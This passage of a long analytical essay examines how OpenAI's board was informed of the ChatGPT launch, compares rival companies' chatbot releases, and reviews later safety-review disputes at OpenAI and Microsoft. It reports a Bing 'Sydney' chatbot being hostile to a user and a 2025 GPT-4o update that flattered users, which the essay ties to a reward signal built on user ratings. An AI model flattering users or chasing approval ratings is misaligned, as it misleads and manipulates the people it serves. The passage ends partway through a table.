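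Altman may have had a related duty as an officer. In January 2023, in a case involving McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to the board. But the ruling came two months after the launch, and a research preview that testers considered no riskier than existing models was not much of a warning sign.

The law requires very little of a board, so a board can comply and still do its job badly. On the public record, none of the outside directors had asked before November 2022 for notice of every release. Mowshowitz wrote that the board had tried for years without success to introduce new procedures, but he didn't say that they included notice of releases. Toner's remark that she was used to not being informed counts against both Altman and the directors, because it suggests that he had for some time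 been leaving them uninformed and that they had noticed and put up with it.

Labenz gives the most vivid account of the board in those weeks. OpenAI gave him access to GPT-4 as a customer in August, and he spent two months testing it for about 80 hours a week. He concluded that the company was not on track to control its next models. When OpenAI's staff wouldn't answer his questions about conditions for release, he went to a director, who had seen the model demonstrated but had never used it. The director was confident of getting access on request. "That's on you," Labenz wrote of any director who didn't bother to try it, though he also blamed management.

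OpenAI then removed Labenz from the testing programme for talking to outsiders. Its staff told the director that he couldn't be trusted, and she thanked him and said she would take the matter up internally. This is Labenz's own account, which he published a year later, during the fight over Altman's dismissal. If it is accurate, the director had an independent source of information and let management talk her out of using it.

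Directors might not have learned about ChatGPT even if they had asked more questions. Labenz's conversation took place more than two months after he got access in August, so probably in late October or early November, before executives ordered the release. A director who asked in October what was coming next could have received a full and honest answer about GPT-4 and still been surprised on 30 November. Only a standing rule requiring executives to tell the board about releases in advance would have covered a decision made that late.

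Foley & Lardner thought the six-member board that dismissed Altman lacked members with deep governance experience. That may help explain why nobody had written a rule about notifying the board. The explanation is weaker for the larger board of November 2022, which still included Hoffman, who was also a director of Microsoft.

### If someone had told them

With thirteen days' notice, the six outside directors could have outvoted the three executives and ordered a delay, but I doubt they would have. They would have heard the same low forecasts as everyone else, and been reassured that developers already had similar models. Stopping a free demo on those facts would have looked odd. None of the three directors who have complained seems to have said that she would have voted against it.

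If the directors had been told in advance, they could have asked who had tried to break the chatbot and for how long, whether everyone who dealt with abuse had heard about the launch, and what would make OpenAI take the chatbot down. The launch post didn't answer the last question, and a director could have asked it without knowing anything about neural networks. The directors could also have suggested a cap on sign-ups for the first month, such as 100,000. The cap would have made no difference if OpenAI's forecasts were right, and it would have given the company time to react if they were wrong.

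OpenAI's later experience suggests that a board does use advance notice, mostly to ask for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quoted trial testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had asked for more information or data before its final review on many other occasions. The comparison is loose, because his committee has formal powers over releases that the directors of 2022 aren't known to have had, and it deals with much more capable models.

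If Altman had emailed the board before the launch in November 2022, probably two or three directors would have replied with questions and ChatGPT would still have come out on the day it did. The email would have helped Altman, because Toner could not have used the launch against him eighteen months later.

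## How other developers handled their chatbots before and after the launch

By November 2022, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had chatbots, and each had decided who could use its own. Those decisions give some idea of whether OpenAI's launch was unusual for its time. The rivals' reactions to the launch also matter, because a director who had heard about ChatGPT in advance might well have asked how competitors would respond.

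### Google's limited tests of LaMDA

For about two years, Google's executives had been turning down requests to release a chatbot. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had developed one first called Meena and later LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). They asked the company to let outside researchers use it, to build it into Google's voice assistant and later to offer a public demo. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives refused several times. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said they rejected even a limited release because the chatbot didn't meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked the two researchers to stay but wouldn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots in 2022.

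Google may have come close to releasing a chatbot that year. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered launching a version of LaMDA at its May conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused internal controversy. At the conference, Google instead announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying small experiments. On 25 August, Google began admitting small groups of Americans who had asked for access, as SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported.

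Google (2022) described the app's three LaMDA demos when it brought them to New Zealand in October. In one, LaMDA described a place the user named. In another, it broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in the third it talked about dogs "and only dogs". Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Like OpenAI, Google wanted feedback, but it collected it from far fewer people and on a much narrower range of subjects.

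LaMDA had been through eleven ethics reviews by the end of the year, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Reviewers could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations or call for more thorough changes. Google told them to treat risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and also to consider the harm of not launching. Frequency depends on how many people use a product, so this method could have accounted for the number of users, which Schulman's comparison of ChatGPT with existing models left out.

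The process may have been less strict than it sounds. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg article, cites two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", except for some sensitive subjects and the cloud business. Still, nobody has described ChatGPT going through anything like eleven reviews.

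Google's restrictions also limited what it could learn from public use. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *Google Has a Plan to Stop Its New AI From Being Dirty*, thought Google should let outsiders do more than try limited demos, so that they could contribute to the safety work. A demo in which the chatbot talks only about dogs, for example, won't reveal that people will post thousands of its wrong answers on Stack Overflow.

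DeepMind, Google's sister company, was even more cautious. It had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that was trained with human feedback and could search the internet, but decided not to release it for safety reasons, The Decoder reported.

### Meta's two demos and Anthropic's delay

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022, with fewer restrictions than Google placed on LaMDA. The chatbot soon made racist comments, but Meta defended it and left it up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said people had found the chatbot boring because the company had made it safe. For example, the chatbot changed the subject when users asked about religion.

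In mid-November, at about the time OpenAI's executives ordered the release of ChatGPT, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work. Critics complained that its summaries of research were inaccurate and sometimes biased, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. ChatGPT had similar faults, but OpenAI kept it available. One reason may be that OpenAI had warned users about false answers from the start and hadn't offered ChatGPT as a scientific tool. Still, Galactica's withdrawal shows that a company could quickly take down a popular model's demo if it wanted to.

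A person familiar with Meta's deliberations told The Philadelphia Inquirer that employees had to answer questions about the risks of a product or paper before releasing it, including how people might misinterpret it. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked some against a 2011 agreement on users' data with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. It isn't clear which of these checks BlenderBot 3 and Galactica went through, or who gave final approval for either.

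Anthropic had the most restrictive policy of the three. The company later said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Outsiders know little about the internal review behind the delay.

| System | Who decided | Known review | Access in 2022 | What happened |
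|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google executives | Eleven ethics reviews and adversarial testing | Small groups, three narrow demos | Still in limited testing when ChatGPT came out |
| BlenderBot 3 | Unclear | General Meta procedures | The public | Made racist comments, but Meta left it up |
| Galactica | Unclear | General Meta procedures | The public, for three days | Meta withdrew it after criticism |
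| Claude | Anthropic's leaders | Unclear | No public access | Released in March 2023 |
| ChatGPT | Altman and Schulman, by most accounts | Red-teaming, a private beta and limited evaluations | Anyone with an account | A million users in five days |

OpenAI was therefore not the first company to offer the public a free chatbot after modest checks. Meta had done so three months earlier with BlenderBot 3. People at OpenAI could have cited that release as a sign that a flawed chatbot might do little damage because few people would care about it, or cited Meta's Galactica as a sign that a confident, inaccurate model could become an embarrassment within days.

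### Google's "code red" and Bard

Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". Pichai changed the plans of many groups. Google reassigned employees from several departments to help develop AI products before its conference in May, including some from Trust and Safety who would normally have looked for problems in those products.

Google's leaders were more cautious when they spoke to the whole staff that month. Employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google, which had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and that the technology wasn't ready for a broad release, according to a CNBC report in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

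Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a slide presentation from around January reported in *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023), a partial copy of a New York Times article. The presentation also described a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

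Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had already told the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to fast-track AI projects, according to a recording of Jen Gennai, who ran the company's Responsible Innovation group. Some of the executives said they would keep to their safety standards. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, describes the recording.

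Gennai met with her own group in December. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she said that child safety still had to reach 100%. But for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough instead of 99%, Insurance Journal reported. Insurance Journal didn't explain how Google calculated the scores. If they measured the share of tests that a product passed, the lower fairness scores would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

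Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. That month an employee called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March two members of Gennai's group recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard wasn't ready.

Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai took the recommendation out of the report and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch. In these statements she didn't deny removing the recommendation, so the leaders may have approved Bard without seeing the recommendation.

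Bard opened to some users on 21 March. Google called it an "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults. OpenAI's "research preview" label also made faults easier to forgive, whatever OpenAI's reason for choosing it. At Google, people whose job was to review the product did at least object in writing, and nobody has described a similar objection at OpenAI.

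The hurry continued after the launch. The Information reported later in 2023 that managers talked about working at "Bard speed". Lawyers could finish reviewing a new feature in one day, and a feature that might once have taken three months took a week.

### Microsoft's earlier start

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Nadella was delighted by the timing, and *Google Gemini* quotes him as saying he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

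Microsoft was planning a chatbot well before ChatGPT's release. Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in writing that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Over the summer Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use AI. In October, a month before ChatGPT's release and so not in response to it, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023.

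The launch probably added to the pressure. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems the company could fix later. He believed that the first company to release a product usually wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. Microsoft had already had to make such a fix in February, when it limited the length of Bing conversations after users reported inaccurate and disturbing replies.

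Schillace's theory has held up poorly, since being a few months late evidently did Google no lasting harm. By May 2026 Google had 900 million regular users of Gemini, its successor to Bard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

### "Decoding Intentions" and the value of waiting

Toner criticised the launch's effect on rivals before she became known for her complaint about not being told about the launch. Her criticism appeared in the October 2023 paper that led to her dispute with Altman. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre where she worked, published the paper, on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) describes the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" and contrasts this with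 Anthropic's restraint in holding back Claude.

Their argument depends on the idea of a costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action that costs the sender something if it fails to keep its word. Any company can say that it cares about safety. A company that gives up money for safety is more convincing, because one that cared only about profit would be less likely to do the same. The paper describes four ways to create such costs:

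- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying up front, for example for testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting costs that continue into the future.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to understand.

Imbrie and colleagues classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company was giving up future revenue. They considered OpenAI's GPT-4 system card a less successful attempt to signal responsibility.

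An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is evidence that a company values safety. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to any AI company, and waiting costs $80 million in lost sales. A company interested only in money won't wait, so one that does must value safety itself at $30 million or more. If waiting costs only $20 million, a company interested only in money will wait too, so outsiders can't tell from the delay whether a company values safety.

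Nobody outside Anthropic knows which case was closer to the truth. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the problems with such signals, meaning how easily a company can send one without doing what it is supposed to represent. A company whose chatbot isn't ready, or that can't afford to run it for millions of people, will also hold it back. A signal's meaning also depends on context. Google held back Meena and LaMDA for longer than Anthropic held back Claude, and many Google employees saw this as a missed opportunity.

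Anthropic's delay also failed to reassure OpenAI, whose executives reportedly hurried ChatGPT out after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. A public commitment to wait might have worked better, since rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about, but OpenAI would then also have known that it had time to release a chatbot first.

The first half of the paper's argument, about corner-cutting, has stronger support. Google's changes began within weeks of the launch, and both its managers and its employees linked them to ChatGPT. The paper's wording, "appeared to", was suitably cautious in 2023 and still fits what is known about Google.

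### Whether the launch started a race

Other companies had similar technology and would probably have released it before long, though many writers, including Capelouto (2023) in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, credit ChatGPT with starting an "arms race". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ChatGPT's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Google had been demonstrating AI-written search answers internally since early 2022, and Lemoine said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of that year. Microsoft was building its chatbot, and Character had already released one.

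OpenAI's original plan to release GPT-4 with a few chatbots in early 2023 may be the best evidence for this reply. If the company had not released ChatGPT, the public would probably have gotten a better OpenAI chatbot about three and a half months later, and Google would have had at least as much reason to panic.

Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has called Google's LaMDA "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". According to Windows Central, he added that he and his colleagues were frustrated because they couldn't launch it. His account supports the claim that Google had the technology, but it also suggests that Google would have kept LaMDA in testing for longer without an outside shock.

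The launch probably brought forward a race that was coming anyway and made Google less careful when it joined. A few months' difference matters if companies would have used the time for testing, but it is a much smaller effect than starting a race that would otherwise never have happened.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies collectively. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety. He thinks the lack of a rule making every company wait matters more than one company's delay in 2022.

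Internal documents from before 30 November 2022 could settle much of this. If Google's November release calendar already listed a public chatbot for early 2023, with the lower fairness score, ChatGPT changed little. If LaMDA had no release date until December, and Google lowered its standards only then, the case against the launch would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether reviews sped up for products that didn't compete with ChatGPT. Technology companies were cutting costs that winter, and Google's January layoffs included at least three people from its responsible AI team, so some of the weaker scrutiny might have happened anyway.

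Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's files public, but no court case has done the same for Google, Meta or Anthropic's files on these decisions. Most of the detail about Google comes from two newspaper investigations, one based on accounts from 18 current and former employees and the other on accounts from 15 from Google and Microsoft. Some people may have spoken to both newspapers, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. Google probably looks worse than it should beside Anthropic, because many more people have described what happened inside Google. Even with complete records, five decisions at four companies of very different sizes would be a small sample.

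## Later disputes over safety review at OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a formal safety review, and no known rule required one. Over the next two and a half years, the company wrote more rules about testing its models, and several people, most of them former employees, accused it or Microsoft of skipping or rushing reviews. If these later cases resemble the launch, the lack of a formal review was probably a habit. If OpenAI normally reviewed its releases carefully, the launch may have been an exception, made because the company expected little of an old model.

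Different things went wrong in these cases, so different remedies would have been needed.

| Release | Date | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | No known rule required a review | A rule triggered by wider access |
| Test of GPT-4 in India, through Microsoft's Bing | Second half of 2022 | Microsoft skipped a required review | A technical block on using the model before approval |
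| GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 | 2023 | Altman wrongly said that the lawyers had exempted it, according to Murati | Exemptions in writing |
| GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images | May 2024 | OpenAI rushed the tests | A minimum testing period |
| Update to GPT-4o | April 2025 | OpenAI overruled its testers' unease | Testers with the power to stop a release |

### GPT-4's long testing and the trial in India

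GPT-4 is OpenAI's best example of a careful release from this period. It had six months of safety work, with more than 50 outside experts, and went before the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. Microsoft then separately reviewed the Bing chatbot that used the model. Microsoft said some testers attacked the chatbot, while others used it normally to find problems that could arise without bad intent. It released the chatbot in stages so it could fix faults before more people got access.

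Nathan Labenz, the outside tester who took his worries to a director, thought OpenAI's testing programme "wasn't up to par". He counted only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, though his count may be lower than OpenAI's because he saw only the group at work that autumn. He wrote that most had little skill at writing prompts. They often underestimated GPT-4 because their wording stopped it from reasoning step by step, and OpenAI's staff gave them little direction or feedback. Even so, outsiders had months to find faults in GPT-4, whereas most of the deliberate attacks on ChatGPT took place in less than two weeks.

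In a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose, reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. By his account, the safety board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

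Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, telling Roose that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved it. But Microsoft soon changed its account. In a letter to Altman that August, Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that the company had admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

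Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also puzzling, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint panel's procedures dated from 2021. The panel may have changed its name. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial didn't count as a release, which would have been a better defence than a denial it had to withdraw.

The test probably overlapped with the preparations for ChatGPT. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so if Kokotajlo has the year right, Microsoft tested it on users in India between August and December 2022. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) described a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release and about six days after OpenAI's executives ordered the launch. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and, when he threatened to report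 it, had told him that nobody would listen to him or believe him.

Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, and it's uncertain which model produced them. Microsoft said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, "based on earlier models", that it had been testing in India since late 2020. GPT-4 didn't exist in 2020, so Microsoft must have switched models, but it hasn't said when. However, Microsoft (2023) wrote in a guide to the new Bing that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release.

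If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, some members of the public were using OpenAI's strongest model a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. This would weaken the argument that OpenAI was being prudent by starting with GPT-3.5, although Microsoft appears to have made the decision in India.

The skipped review may have had practical consequences. In February 2023, users of the new Bing got similarly hostile replies, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of lab testing, but a user in India had apparently encountered the problem three months earlier. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist, drew attention to Gupta's post and noted that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If the panel had known about the test beforehand, it could have asked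 to see users' complaints before Bing's wider release. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first, or what it had learned there.

OpenAI's nonprofit board doesn't seem to have heard about the test from Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's 2025 book about him, lists this among the reasons the directors came to distrust him. It isn't clear when Altman found out. According to the same summary, he told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned it had approved only one. That would be more serious than not telling them about ChatGPT, because it would have given the directors a false belief about a safety review.

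Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, also criticized the India test. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on a Thursday in May 2026, the same day they called a former director and an expert on nonprofits, Piedmont Exedra reported. According to TechCrunch, Campbell said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted the company to have safety processes that people knew it followed reliably.

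She argues that if people habitually skip a review whenever they feel sure a model is harmless, the review protects only against risks they already worry about and will fail when they are confident and wrong. But reviewing every harmless model wastes time, and people soon stop taking a pointless review seriously. Allowing exemptions could meet both concerns if someone other than the people who want to release the model decides on them. Microsoft apparently didn't ask for an exemption in India.

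OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Her opinion, which may well be right, has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review. OpenAI's reply to Kokotajlo in 2024 had been just as general. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

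### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing exemption

In 2023, OpenAI itself apparently came close to skipping a review. Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no, according to The Verge's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026).

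The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* repeated that identification. Hagey's book named the same model a year before the trial. These sources may not be independent, because the book and the magazine may both have drawn on the memo that Sutskever prepared for the directors, and Murati supplied most of the screenshots in it.

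Murati testified that after speaking to Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. Hagey reported that the company's top lawyer denied saying GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, according to *Sam Altman firing drama detailed in new book excerpt*. Murati then made sure that the model went through the panel anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. TokenFeed is a machine-written news digest, so this is weaker evidence than the testimony and Hagey's reporting, but it is consistent with her checking with Kwon. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore probably reviewed.

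Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some interest in the dispute. But she wanted Altman to stay in 2023, and she described her criticism of him as "completely management related". Her testimony is good evidence that he told her something false, but weaker evidence that he lied, because he could have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon. An exemption also wouldn't have been absurd, since GPT-4 Turbo was an update of a model that the panel had already reviewed, and a company might ask its lawyers whether the agreement with Microsoft required another review.

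Altman doesn't appear to have given a specific public answer to this accusation. When Musk's lawyer asked him under cross-examination whether he was trustworthy and always told the truth, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy and was sure there had been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Few honest people could say otherwise, so his answer doesn't help much in judging the accusation.

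OpenAI looks a little better here than it did at the launch. No account describes anyone asking in November 2022 whether ChatGPT needed a review. A year later the question did come up, and Murati, a senior executive, checked the answer with Kwon. But she checked only because she was suspicious. If the rules had required Kwon to put every exemption in writing, she wouldn't have needed to ask him.

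### One week for GPT-4o

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI had a written procedure for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severely harm or kill many people. In 2023 OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would test new models before release. GPT-4o was the first big test of the procedure.

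The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

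A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the newspaper a more favourable account, also anonymously. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had prepared in several ways:

- It held practice runs in the weeks before the launch, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.
- It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
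- It warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new internal panel that advised OpenAI's leaders on the results, that there would be little time to study them.
- It agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback is the most reassuring item because it meant that test results could change what OpenAI released. Nobody has described anything similar for ChatGPT. If Sutskever's ten questions had gone worse, OpenAI could only have cancelled or postponed the launch. But the fallback plan protected the release date as well as the public, and it depended on somebody recognising an alarming result quickly, when the advisers had been told not to expect much time.

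The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI could have cancelled the party if the model had failed. The invitations do suggest that OpenAI's leaders thought of the tests as a formality. Even so, the tests could have given the right answer, and no one in the article claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous. The employees complained that OpenAI would have found it hard to act on a bad result.

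Held replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The preparedness team member partly agreed with the critics, saying this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its approach.

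Two well-known remarks from the same period are weaker evidence about GPT-4o. Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, three months before the launch, so he must have been describing earlier products. His remark is better evidence that GPT-4o wasn't the first release with a tight deadline.

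### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of the update's review and the decision to release it.

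An update normally went through four kinds of checks. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. Expert testers talked to the model to get a sense of how it behaved, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

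The automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It chose to release the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The testers had noticed a real problem but could not name it. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so it would be slightly unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a warning about flattery. But OpenAI's process gave very little weight to problems that testers could not name. The company also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although people there had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

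Part of the cause was a new reward signal that OpenAI added for this update, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In training, a reply's score combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the remaining weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

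- Honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third. Training favours honesty below that value and flattery above it. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which kind of reply the model learns, even though each signal looks useful by itself.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which a model trained to win users' approval would do well. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the people doing the vibe checks.

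OpenAI could at least reverse the decision quickly. After watching early reactions over the weekend, it could see by Sunday, 27 April, that the updated model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. This was a clear improvement on 2022, when OpenAI named no conditions for withdrawing ChatGPT. But the fix still came after release, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded from OpenAI's own statements that the company had released the update prematurely.

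OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly. It also planned to give willing users early access to some updates and to add tests for sycophancy. The company admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it listed among its lessons that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had similarly underestimated the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

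### How typical these cases were

These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody complained. Kokotajlo and Campbell had left OpenAI, Murati's testimony came out through Musk's lawsuit, and ChatGPT's users could see the sycophantic update for themselves. People have little reason to tell a reporter about a review that caught a problem early and briefly delayed a release. The public record therefore probably makes OpenAI look more careless than it was, although some skipped reviews may also be missing from it.

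OpenAI's account of the withdrawn April update gives a rough idea of the missing successes. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and at least four of them stayed in use. That doesn't prove that their reviews were good, since a harmless update can pass a lax review without causing trouble. Better evidence comes from cases where a review changed a release, such as the outside testing that OpenAI used to fix problems in GPT-4, the features it held back from GPT-4o, and the two delays that Zico Kolter's safety committee requested.

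Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a detailed list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, the circumstances in which this was allowed, and a chart of who could veto a release. They also asked what capability threshold triggered a review by the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the list or the threshold, which outsiders would need to judge its whole record on safety review.

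The available evidence suggests that OpenAI was as careless with some later releases as it was with ChatGPT, but not with all of them. It took the most care over GPT-4, which it expected to matter a great deal. It was less careful with ChatGPT and the April update, which it expected to be minor, and Altman's mistaken claim about GPT-4 Turbo also concerned a revision of an existing model. GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI knew it was a major release and hurried the tests anyway. The fixed launch date seems to have caused the rush, as it had with ChatGPT, when executives gave the team two weeks that included Thanksgiving.

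## Whether the release rules of 2026 would have covered the launch

OpenAI seems to have taken the least care over releases it expected to be minor, so it matters whether its newer rules cover such releases. By December 2026 the company had written several layers of rules and made commitments to two state attorneys general. It was also subject to new laws in California and the European Union, and in September it had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

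On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened a free chatbot, built on an older model, to anyone with an account, and it expected a small audience. Most of the rules of 2026 apply to dangerous abilities or very large training runs, so they might miss a launch that mattered because of how many people could use the product.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reviews or hears | Who can stop a release | Would the launch have triggered it? |
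|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of a dangerous capability | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders, or the board | No |
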